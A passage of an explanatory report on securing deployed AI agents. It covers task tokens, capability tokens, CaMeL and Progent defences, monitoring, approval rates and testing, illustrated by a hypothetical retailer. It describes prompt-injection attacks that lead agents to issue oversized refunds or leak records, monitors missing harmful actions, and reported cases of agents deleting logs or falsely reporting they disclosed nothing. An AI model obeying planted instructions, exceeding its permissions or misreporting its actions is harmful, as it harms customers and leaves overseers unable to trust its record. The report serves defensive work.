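Nobody can tell from these cases how often agents fail, because the number of tasks agents complete without trouble is unknown. Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data-security company Cyera, made one of the larger attempts to count failures. They collected 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and identified 344 verified cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker.

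The number of incidents rose sharply from December 2025, after only 27 in the previous eleven months. Halamish and Tokarev point out that coding agents were spreading through companies at the same time. If the number of agents grew as fast as the number of incidents, the rate of incidents per agent did not rise.

The count is also uncertain. Halamish and Tokarev used Claude Opus 4.7 to sort the reports before people reviewed them. The two also included robotaxi incidents, though few customers would think of robotaxis as business agents. Their three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218 rather than 188. Some incidents may belong to two categories, but the article doesn't explain the difference.

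Surveys that count affected organisations don't measure how often agents cause incidents per task. Kiteworks' *AI Agent Incidents* reports research by the Cloud Security Alliance and Token Security in which 65% of organisations said that AI agents had caused at least one cybersecurity incident in the past year. If tasks are independent and equally risky, a 65% chance of an incident within a year corresponds to about one incident in 3,500 tasks for a company whose agents complete 10 tasks a day, but about one in 350,000 for a company whose agents complete 1,000 a day.

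For some failures, a rate can be calculated. When a developer tells Claude Code to stop asking about a command, the program saves the command, including any password in it, in a settings file. Apiiro, an application security company, searched GitHub for public copies of this file. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro found secrets in 1,994 of 103,617 code repositories, or about 2%. This figure covers only repositories whose owners had published the file, so it is not the share of Claude Code users who leak a password.

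Companies choose which incidents to publish. NordLayer and Cyera sell protection against the failures they describe. OpenAI published its account after it had a fix to announce. Replit had little choice about disclosing its incident, because Lemkin was describing his experiment in public as it happened. A less prominent customer might have lost a database in the same way, restored it, and told only the support desk.

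Public reports probably overstate the share of failures that are easy to notice. In Halamish and Tokarev's collection, 65 incidents involved deleted data or code, compared with 22 exposures of data or secrets and 23 errors that silently corrupted records or results. A company soon notices that its database is gone, but it may never learn that an agent sent a file to the wrong person, or may decide the leak is too small to report.

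The retailer could have the same experience. In the earlier calculation, the support agent sent one shopper's details to another in one of every 10,000 emails, or about 36 times a year. If one recipient in twenty complained, the retailer would receive about two complaints a year.

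## Access controls that limit a deployed agent

A retailer that receives complaints about two of 36 leaks can't rely on noticing and correcting mistakes. It can prevent some by limiting the credentials the agent holds, the actions other systems accept from it and the places it can send data. These limits still work when an attacker fools the model, if ordinary software enforces them.

### A separate identity for the agent

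If the support agent runs under the head of support's login, the customer database can't distinguish its requests from hers, and the retailer can't reduce the agent's access without reducing hers. Microsoft advises companies to give each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a written purpose. The agent keeps the same identity throughout its life and holds extra privileges only while its work requires them. Each role should cover a small task, such as creating a draft ticket, rather than the work of a whole department.

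Microsoft also describes how companies gradually move away from this. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because it is quick to set up. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants it broader write access than the job requires. Temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent. If several agents share one secret key, the logs don't show which of them acted, and cancelling the key stops them all.

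A separate identity can also cause harm if it is the only thing the other system checks. An agent is the confused deputy from the salary example if its own account can open every personnel file and it answers any employee's questions. The personnel system needs to check both which agent is making the request and on whose behalf. OpenAI therefore treats an agent's identity as a combination of its software, the running copy doing the work, the task, and often the session.

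### Following one task token

A task token is a credential for one piece of work. In OpenAI's description, it ties the task to the user or system that started it and to the running agent, and it can state the purpose and the limits. The token's life at the retailer might go as follows, with invented details:

1. **Issue.** The email about the broken kettle arrives. The retailer's ticket software matches the sender's address to order 4417 and asks the authorisation server for a task token. The head of support has approved this kind of task, so the token names her as the person the agent is working for.
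2. **Exchange.** The harness sends the task token to the server and asks for access to the customer database. The server returns a second token that only the database accepts.
3. **Check.** The database checks the signature, the expiry time and the order number on every request. The harness repeats the exchange when the agent needs a refund.
4. **Revocation.** The agent closes the ticket, and the server stops issuing tokens for the task.

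| | Task token | Database token | Refund token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person represented | Head of support | Head of support | Head of support |
| Agent | Support agent | Support agent | Support agent |
| Accepted by | Authorisation server | Customer database | Billing agent |
| Permits | Resolving one complaint | Reading order 4417 | A refund of up to $200 on order 4417 |
| Lasts | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

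The harness keeps all three tokens out of the model's context, so a planted instruction can't make the model reveal them. The hidden request for ten customer records now fails at the database because the token covers only one order.

OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave an issued token valid, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. The database could check with the server before every request that the token is still valid, but this adds a delay. If it instead accepts the token's signature until the token expires, an agent that makes one request a second could make 300 more in the five minutes after the retailer tries to stop it.

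### How token exchange records who acts for whom

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is a published standard for the exchange in step 2. It defines how a program swaps one token for another and allows two kinds of result. In impersonation, the new token looks as if the head of support had obtained it herself. In delegation, the new token still names her as its subject but adds an "act" entry that names the support agent as the current actor. An optional "may_act" entry in the original token identifies who may take that role.

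Suppose the billing agent then exchanges the refund token for one that the payment system accepts. The new token lists the billing agent as the current actor and the support agent, in a nested entry, as an earlier actor. Under the standard, earlier actors are listed for information only, and the payment system must not use them to decide what to allow. If it looks up the current actor's limit, it will find the billing agent's limit of $10,000.

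The token's permissions therefore have to include the $200 limit. An ordinary OAuth scope such as "refund" has no field for an amount, but an extension called Rich Authorization Requests adds one. The authorisation server must also block any increase in the amount in a later token exchange, because the standard lets the server's policy determine how much access each new token grants.

### Capability tokens and the $200 limit

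A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies both an object and what its holder may do with it. The Tymshare compiler could have avoided overwriting the billing file if users had been required to give it a capability for the file that would receive their debugging notes. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have had no capability for writing to it to give the compiler.

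Macaroons, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, are capability tokens that any holder can restrict further without contacting the issuer. They rely on HMAC, a function that turns a key and some text into a short code. Calculating the code is easy, but working backwards from the code to the key is practically impossible. The billing software keeps a secret key K, and each restriction produces a new code from the previous one:

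**s₀ = HMAC(K, token ID)**

**s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "refund at most $200")**

**s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "order 4417 only")**

The support agent's harness receives the token ID, the text of both restrictions and the final code, s₂. It can attenuate the token by adding a third restriction, because it can calculate s₃ from s₂. It can't remove the second restriction, because that would require s₁, which it can't work out from s₂. The billing software recalculates the chain from K, compares the result with the final code it received and checks the request against every restriction.

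With this token, the attack that earlier obtained $10,000 goes differently:

1. The support agent obeys the hidden line and asks the billing agent for $10,000. The harness attaches the token.
2. The billing software confirms that the token is genuine, reads "refund at most $200" and rejects the request.
3. The attacker's text persuades the support agent to add a restriction of its own, "refund at most $10,000". The result is the same, because a request must satisfy every restriction.

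The limit stays at $200, and the ticket software could lower it to $60 by adding the kettle's price as another restriction. But the billing software must make payments only if the caller's token authorises them. If it falls back on the billing agent's own $10,000 permission when a token fails, the retailer has a confused deputy again. It must also keep a record of the tokens it has accepted, or the support agent could present the same $200 token fifty times. Anyone who steals a macaroon can use it, so a short expiry time is a sensible extra restriction.

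### Rules on each tool call

Customers can also place a check between the model and its tools. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a program that compares each call with rules about the tool's name and arguments. For the kettle complaint, the rules might let the agent read order 4417, email the address on file, and request a refund of up to $200. The program blocks a call if a "forbid" rule matches it or no "allow" rule does. It then returns the reason to the agent, which can try another way of finishing the task.

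Nobody would write such a list for every email, so a language model writes it from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. A separate program, called an SMT solver, then works out whether the new rules would allow anything that the old ones blocked. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only if

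**A(P′) ⊆ A(P)**

Any other change needs approval. A planted instruction may mislead the model that writes the rules, but it can't add a permission unless a person approves the change or has chosen a setting that allows it.

The original tests of Progent used GPT-4o and AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on task completion. These scores are now mostly of historical interest because the model and most of the attacks are old. The low rate is more impressive because Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of the rules to imitate a careless user. But they also let the agent use non-sensitive read-only tools freely, so the tests show little about how well Progent limits what an agent reads.

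*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because it covers only tool calls, not attacks on the agent's written answers, and because it depends on correct and complete rules. At the retailer, a rule can easily check an email's recipient but can hardly check whether the text is true.

### Separating trusted instructions from untrusted data

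The CaMeL defence prevents untrusted data from adding steps to an agent's plan by having a model write the plan before reading that data. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, CaMeL divides the work between two models. The privileged model sees only trusted instructions and descriptions of the tools, and writes the plan as a Python program. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Separate software runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and can check each tool call against a policy before making it.

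For a complaint, the privileged model might write this plan:

1. Look up the sender's latest order.
2. Have the quarantined model read the email and choose a reason from a fixed list.
3. If the reason is "arrived broken", request a refund of the price in the order record.
4. Send a standard reply to the address on file.

A hidden instruction in the email reaches only the quarantined model. It can make that model choose the wrong reason, so a dishonest shopper might get $60 for a kettle that works. The instruction can't change the amount or add a step that emails customer records.

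The drawback is that the privileged model must plan for results it hasn't seen. It needs an exact description of what each tool returns, and it can't easily handle a request such as "do whatever the attached list says".

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* also proposes a repair for the weakness described earlier, in which untrusted text from one agent reached another as a trusted instruction. The repair gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the software keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. Across five models, with 949 attack cases each, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately and 0% with the repair. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even with no defence, so the test could not show any benefit for that model. The attacks were fixed in advance, and a more determined attacker might have succeeded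 more often.

### Security gained and work lost

Two 2026 studies give a fairer picture than the early scores. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an adaptive attacker. Another model writes the planted instruction, receives only a report of whether it worked, and has six rounds to improve it. The table shows results for 57 AgentDojo tasks and 389 attack cases. The columns without a defence combine the study's separate results for banking, messaging and travel.

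| Model | Tasks completed: no defence | Progent | CaMeL | Attacks successful: no defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 63.2% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 73.7% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 57.9% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.5% | 78.9% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 63.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

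Progent reduced the task completion rate by 3.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and CaMeL reduced it by 25 to 51. CaMeL usually blocked more attacks, but the difference was sometimes tiny. With Claude Haiku 4.5, only seven attacks succeeded without a defence. CaMeL stopped five of them but reduced the completion rate by 30 points.

These are mostly small, cheap models, and stronger ones seem to lose less performance under CaMeL's restrictions. On a different set of 112 workplace tasks, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* found that CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

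*The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a smaller test from November, again found CaMeL to be the safest and most restrictive option. CaMeL reduced attack success from 17.5% to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove planted instructions from the text, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. The percentages move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 cases, so the security gap may be three successful attacks with PromptArmor against one with CaMeL. Fixed tests can also overstate how well filters work. In tests by Ma, Li and colleagues, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28% of the adaptive ones.

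Whether CaMeL is worth its cost depends on the losses it prevents. If the retailer uses a strong model, CaMeL makes the agent fail on 13.4% of emails, and an employee handles each of those for $5, then CaMeL costs 67 cents per email. In the earlier calculation, planted refund requests cost the retailer 10 cents per email when the $200 limit appeared only in the agent's instructions, so CaMeL would cost more than it saved. If hostile emails rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, the loss would rise to $2 per email, and CaMeL would be worth its cost.

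But enforcing the $200 limit in the billing software would reduce that $2 to 4 cents, without blocking any legitimate refund under $200. The retailer should do this first. CaMeL makes more sense for losses that have no such simple limit, such as the theft of customer records.

### Outbound allow-lists and the Rule of Two

An outbound allow-list lists the only destinations an agent can send data to, such as certain websites or email addresses. The network or mail server blocks everything else. OpenAI recommends this alongside limits on tools, because an agent that can run commands and reach any internet address can bypass higher-level controls.

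An allow-list doesn't check what the agent sends. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) observes that if the agent is allowed to send email, a planted instruction can still make it send sensitive data in a plausible message. An approved service may also pass data on, as in EchoLeak, where the stolen data left through Microsoft's own services.

The retailer could use an allow-list that lets the support agent email only the address on file for the order. This would keep customer records from strangers, but not from an attacker who placed the order herself. She could ask for ten other customers' records and receive them in the reply. The database token blocks this because it lets the agent read only her order, but neither control is enough alone.

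Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, turns Willison's three-condition combination into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrusted input
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should not work unsupervised. A person or some other reliable check must approve what it does. The third property is broader than Willison's outbound channel, so the rule also covers deletions and payments.

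The support agent has all three properties. The earlier design would avoid combining them in a single session, because one agent reads the email and passes on only a form with fixed choices.

The rule works well for quick screening but is too crude for certifying that an agent is safe. An agent that reads public comments and edits a public website has only two of the properties, but an attacker could still use it to deface the site. In the test by Singapore and South Korea, agents disclosed confidential data without any planted instructions. Stored memory can carry untrusted text from one session into the next, where the retailer might count it as trusted.

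### What permissions cannot express

In OpenAI's example of the invoice agent that renews a subscription, the agent has every permission it needs. The payment system receives the same request to pay the supplier $400 whether the payment settles an old bill or commits the company to another year. The renewal is a problem if it isn't part of the agent's task, but neither the credential nor the payment request shows whether it is.

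The company could add a rule that the agent may pay only against an unpaid invoice in the company's records. This would stop the renewal if no invoice exists yet. If the supplier has already sent a renewal invoice, the payment would still go through, and the company would need another rule requiring a purchase order, because each rule covers only a case that somebody has thought of.

A task token for a narrow purpose, such as "pay invoice 881", would also block the renewal. A token for "keep invoice processing running" would not, and the agent could reasonably conclude that it needed the document-signing service for that task. OpenAI's solution limits the agent's authority to the task and requires separate approval for any new commitment. The payment software then has to recognise a new commitment, for example by treating the first payment of each contract term differently from later ones.

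Permissions also can't determine which of several permitted choices is best. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as text that persuades an agent to prefer one seller's product. They dropped two such attacks from their tests, which both tried to steer the agent towards a particular hotel. In the *AutoDojo* tests, every attack that got past CaMeL was in the travel tasks, perhaps because those attacks also influenced a choice between permitted options.

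### Narrowing permissions when the task is unclear

Limiting an agent to the permissions it needs requires knowing what those are. Companies often buy agents because the agents can work out the steps of a task themselves, so the customer has to guess which permissions those steps will require. An agent with too few permissions keeps failing, but granting more than it needs leaves in place the risk that the limits were meant to reduce.

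Progent's original results suggest that software can do much of the guessing about which permissions a task needs. Rules that a model wrote from the user's request alone, and never updated, reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%. When Shi and colleagues allowed updates, only 6% of the updates added permissions and so needed approval. In a version where a person reviewed the first rules and every added permission, no attack succeeded. The 6% is a share of updates, not tasks, so it doesn't measure how often a user would be interrupted.

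The 2026 results are much less encouraging for open-ended work. Ma, Li and colleagues also used AgentDyn, a set of 60 less predictable tasks involving code, shopping and everyday errands. Progent reduced the number of completed tasks from 28 to 4 with GPT-4o-mini and from 22 to 1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adaptive attacks still succeeded in 12.7% of cases with GPT-4o-mini.

Vague requests probably explain much of this. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" specifies the action and its details. "Do all the tasks on my to-do list" leaves both to a document that isn't in the rule-writing model's input, so the model often allows only read-only tools. Vague requests are also the riskiest, so the agents whose permissions are hardest to predict are often the ones that most need limits. On the AgentDojo tasks, adaptive attacks against GPT-4o-mini with no defence succeeded 79% of the time when the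 request left the action open and 32% of the time when it specified everything.

Another approach restricts where a tool's arguments may come from instead of which tools the agent may use. A defence called ROPE requires sensitive values, such as a payment recipient, to trace back to the user. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 26 of the 60 AgentDyn tasks under ROPE, compared with 28 without a defence, and 2.9% of adaptive attacks succeeded against ROPE. With Gemini, the number of completed tasks fell from 22 to 15. Several of the researchers behind *AutoDojo* also developed ROPE, so these results need independent confirmation.

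The objection is strong for a general assistant that handles whatever its user asks, but weaker for the support agent, which repeats a few kinds of task. The retailer can start with a short list of permissions, pass each blocked request to an employee, and use the record of refusals to decide which permissions to add. If the list lacks a permission the agent needs, the shopper waits longer for a reply. Microsoft's advice on temporary access helps with rare tasks, because the retailer can grant a permission for one case and then remove it.

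### Where the standards stand

Customers can build most of these controls now, but there are few finished standards for agents. OpenAI's August 2026 guide lists NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative among the frameworks that organisations are still extending to fit agents.

In May 2026, NIST published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which covers the answers to its January request. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that these threats are holding back adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. They asked the government for practical guidance, help with sharing information and support for standards. The summary records the opinions of those who chose to reply, so a customer can't use it as a specification or ask a vendor to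 comply with it.

Token exchange is further along. The IETF has reviewed and approved it as a Proposed Standard, but it leaves gaps when several agents are involved. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing standards have no consistent way to describe delegated actors across token types, or to record what kind of actor each one is. A payment system might therefore receive a request from "support-7" with no indication of whether support-7 is a person or an agent.

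*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a draft by Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), defines six formats for recording a delegation chain, including its earlier actors. The formats differ in how much of the chain each recipient sees and whether the recipient can verify it cryptographically. The choice matters when a request passes between companies, because a vendor may want to prove that the request was authorised without revealing which suppliers handled it.

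Both documents are early drafts by individuals, and IETF drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them. McGuinness's draft had an expiry date of 1 November 2026, and the draft by Prasad and colleagues expires on 17 December. In August 2026, OpenAI's guide described the broader draft on agent authentication by Kasselman and colleagues as an individual work in progress, not an IETF standard.

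The retailer can protect its refunds without waiting for any of this, because it controls the support agent, the billing agent and the authorisation server, and can decide what its own tokens mean. It doesn't control the delivery company's agent, so until the two companies agree on a token format and on who checks the tokens, the retailer would do better to send that agent only a parcel number, without a token.

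## Monitoring, approval and testing in the customer's environment

Access controls can't catch a mistake that stays within the agent's permissions. In the earlier calculation, the support agent refunds $60 without good reason once in every 500 emails, or about twice a day. Each refund is under the $200 limit and for a real order. To find such mistakes, the retailer has to record what the agent does, review the riskier actions and test the agent on its own systems.

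### What a usable record contains

A usable record connects the person who started the work with the agent, the task, the action and the effect. OpenAI lists these details among the minimum a company should collect. The table compares such a record of the kettle refund with an ordinary log entry. Both are invented. In the ordinary log, the support agent shares the account "svc-support" with two other programs.

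| Question | Log under the shared account | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the work? | No entry | Head of support |
| Which agent acted? | "svc-support" | Support agent |
| What was the task? | No entry | Complaint about order 4417 |
| What did the agent do? | "Refund request, 09:14" | Asked the billing agent to refund $60 on order 4417 |
| What changed? | "Success" | The payment system returned $60 to the card used for the order |

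Nobody can reliably fill in the missing entries later or tell which of the three programs made the request. Giving the agent its own account fills in only the second row. To fill in the other rows, the harness must attach a task number to every request. It can take this number from the task token.

The full record is spread across several systems. In OpenAI's description, the gateway that checks access shows what the agent attempted, the machine shows the state of the software, and the harness helps explain why the agent acted. An investigator can use the task number to link the three records. The retailer should also keep records of rejected attempts, so that it can tell a blocked email containing ten customer records from a real leak.

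The agent shouldn't be able to write or edit this record. In the test by Singapore and South Korea, an agent disclosed a customer's warning flag and then reported that it had revealed nothing. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write to any file. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs. The agencies recommend keeping agents in environments with no write access to logs.

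Companies seem to overestimate how much they can see of what their AI agents do. Help Net Security reported on an October 2026 survey of 1,100 decision-makers in which 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took. The article names no sponsor for the survey, though the only company it quotes is Illumio, a security vendor. A company can have a fair overview of its agents' access without a complete record of their actions, so overconfidence doesn't explain the whole gap.

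Other surveys had similar results. In one by the Cloud Security Alliance, 68% of organisations were highly confident in their visibility of agents, yet 82% had found agents in the past year that they hadn't known about. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 46% could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the past 30 days. The Indian organisations in CERT-In's advisory had not noticed that outside agents had reached their systems.

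### False alarms when harm is rare

A monitor is software, often another language model, that checks an agent's actions and raises an alarm about suspicious ones. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful. The monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it raises:

**true alarms = 1 × 0.90 = 0.9**

**false alarms = 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100**

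Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all takes more than eight hours a day and finds at most one harmful action. Better detection hardly helps, because even a monitor that caught every harmful action would still raise 100 false alarms a day. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 11,000 harmless actions.

The company can instead monitor only actions that it can't reverse. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls made through Anthropic's public interface for developers and classed 0.8% as apparently irreversible. At that rate, the company in the example would have 80 actions a day to check. But almost half of the tool calls were for software engineering, while a support agent emails customers all day, and Anthropic counts such emails as irreversible. The last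 row of the table therefore assumes that 10% of the agent's actions are irreversible. Both rows for this restricted monitoring assume that the harmful action is among those checked.

| Actions monitored | Number per day | False alarms per day | True alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.9% |
| Irreversible, 0.8% of the total | 80 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 53% |
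| Irreversible, 10% of the total | 1,000 | 10 | 0.9 | 8% |

Ten false alarms a day is manageable, but the monitor doesn't check reversible actions. If half of all harmful actions are reversible, it catches 45% of the total instead of 90%, and the company has to find the reversible ones in time to undo them.

If an alarm comes after the agent has emailed a customer record to a stranger, the retailer can respond to the leak but cannot prevent it. The monitor therefore has to check the email before the mail server sends it, or the retailer can hold outgoing replies for ten minutes so that an alarm can still stop them.

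### How carefully people approve actions

The most detailed public data on human approval comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

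A controlled experiment provides better evidence of carelessness than a high acceptance rate does, because most commands are safe. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

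The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose, so the experiment probably underestimates how carefully developers protect their own work. The lower stakes less easily explain the decline over a session.

Many real users had stopped reviewing individual commands. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

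The autonomy study, from February 2026, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

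That interpretation is plausible, but users' reasons for interrupting don't show that they were watching for danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a harmful action is not among the five common reasons the study lists. Developers can also test code before they release it, which a retailer can't do with an email that a shopper has already read.

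The same study found that 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound because the model used to label the calls sometimes wrongly classified them as having human involvement. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were presumably about style rather than safety, but a person who rejects a plan has probably read at least some of it. The retailer should therefore ask for approval rarely and describe the consequences when it does. OpenAI advises showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. An employee who is asked "Refund $180 on order 4417, a $60 kettle?" can see that the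 refund is more than the kettle's price, while one who is asked "Allow billing tool?" is likely to approve it by reflex.

### Automated reviewers of actions

An automated reviewer checks an action before it happens and can block it. In Claude Code's auto mode, a well-documented example, a separate model judges whether the user authorised the action. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't see the web pages and files the agent has read, which is where planted instructions usually are.

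The review has two stages. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check with written reasoning reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic measured both on its own data:

| Test set | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
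| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes most false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% rate is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

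In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers rejected six that auto mode would have allowed, so adding tired human reviewers would have raised the total only to 943.

Unclear requests are much harder for auto mode to judge. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026), the first independent evaluation of auto mode, used 128 requests that deliberately left the scope or risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. Among the actions that the reviewing model assessed, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17% figure, because their requests were different and harder. They tested the April version, and Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer. Apollo Research attacked it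 over two weeks, and the reviewer's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Some of Anthropic's other evidence for auto mode is weaker than it looks. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the company's latest models without auto mode, so the reviewer had almost no successful attacks left to stop. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode, and they may have used manual approval for riskier work.

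Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on several plans in August 2026, and by 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

False alarms are less disruptive with an automated reviewer than with a monitor that alerts an employee. At Anthropic's rates, the company with 10,000 actions a day would have 40 false alarms and 0.8 true ones daily. An employee would need more than three hours to investigate 40 alarms, but when auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach. Claude Code returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

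The retailer can't copy auto mode's design directly, because auto mode treats the user's messages as evidence of what the user wants, and the support agent's messages come from shoppers, who might be attackers. The retailer's reviewer would have to compare each action with the retailer's instructions and the order record instead. It would still sometimes be wrong, and OpenAI advises never relying on such a check alone to prevent something that must not happen automatically.

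### Testing the agent on the retailer's own systems

**Shadow running** tests the agent on real work without letting it act. The agent receives copies of incoming emails and chooses actions, which the harness records but does not carry out. Employees still answer the shoppers, and the retailer compares their decisions with the agent's.

At 1,000 emails a day, two weeks of shadow running produce 14,000 cases. If employees checked them all and found no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 4,700. If they checked only 300 and found none, the bound would be about 1%. The vendor's 300 clean runs gave the same bound, but this one would apply to the retailer's own shoppers and records. Shadow running is a weaker test of how the agent handles attacks, because only about 14 of the emails would be hostile at the earlier rate of 1 in 1,000.

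The method has two other weaknesses. If the agent asks for a refund, the harness must simulate the billing agent's answer, so later steps become less realistic. The agent also reads real customer records, which may go to an outside model provider even though nobody receives a reply.

**Staged permissions** let the agent act within limits that the retailer relaxes as evidence builds up. The Five Eyes agencies recommend this approach and advise organisations to reduce an agent's access again after failures. The retailer's stages might be:

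| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Read one order and draft a reply | Employees rarely have to correct the drafts |
| Sending | Send replies to the address on the order | Test emails never obtain another shopper's details |
| Small refunds | Request refunds of up to $20 | Refunds match the order records |
| Full role | Request refunds of up to $200 | The retailer repeats the tests after each change |

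Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Help Net Security that many companies give an agent broad access at first and plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Starting with narrow access avoids this problem. Still, a month without incidents at a $20 payout limit is weak evidence about attacks at a $200 limit, because larger payouts attract more attackers.

**Planted test records** are invented customers that the retailer adds to its real database. No honest task needs them, so an outgoing email that contains one is almost certainly a leak, and an alarm on these records raises hardly any false positives. The method works best for large leaks. Suppose the retailer plants 20 records among 100,000. If the agent leaks 10,000 records at random, the chance that at least one planted record is among them is

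**1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%**

If an agent leaks one record at random, the chance that it is a planted one is only 1 in 5,000. The test by Singapore and South Korea suggests that agents often make small, ordinary disclosures like this, so planted records can't replace checks on individual replies.

**Attacks on the real configuration** fill the gap that shadow running leaves. The retailer keeps the agent's actual instructions, connectors and credentials, and uses invented shoppers with outside mailboxes that it owns. It could try:

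- an email with a hidden request for the planted customers' records
- a request to the billing agent for $300
- a forged note in which a manager approves a large refund
- a supplier's file on the shared drive with a planted instruction.

The tester should check the result in the mail server, the database and the billing software, not in the agent's summary. OpenAI similarly advises companies to follow an attack through to the affected system and confirm that the control there limits the outcome. It also recommends testing connectors in combination.

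If the agent refuses the hidden request, the retailer has seen one favourable run and learned little about how the agent would respond to different wording. If the agent obeys and the database rejects the request because the token covers only one order, the retailer has learned that the limit holds even when the model fails. The tester can check the limit directly by bypassing the model and sending the forbidden request with the agent's credential.

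Because these tests run on live systems, the retailer should begin with requests that would do little harm if they succeeded, and have someone ready to stop the agent.

### Stopping an agent in time

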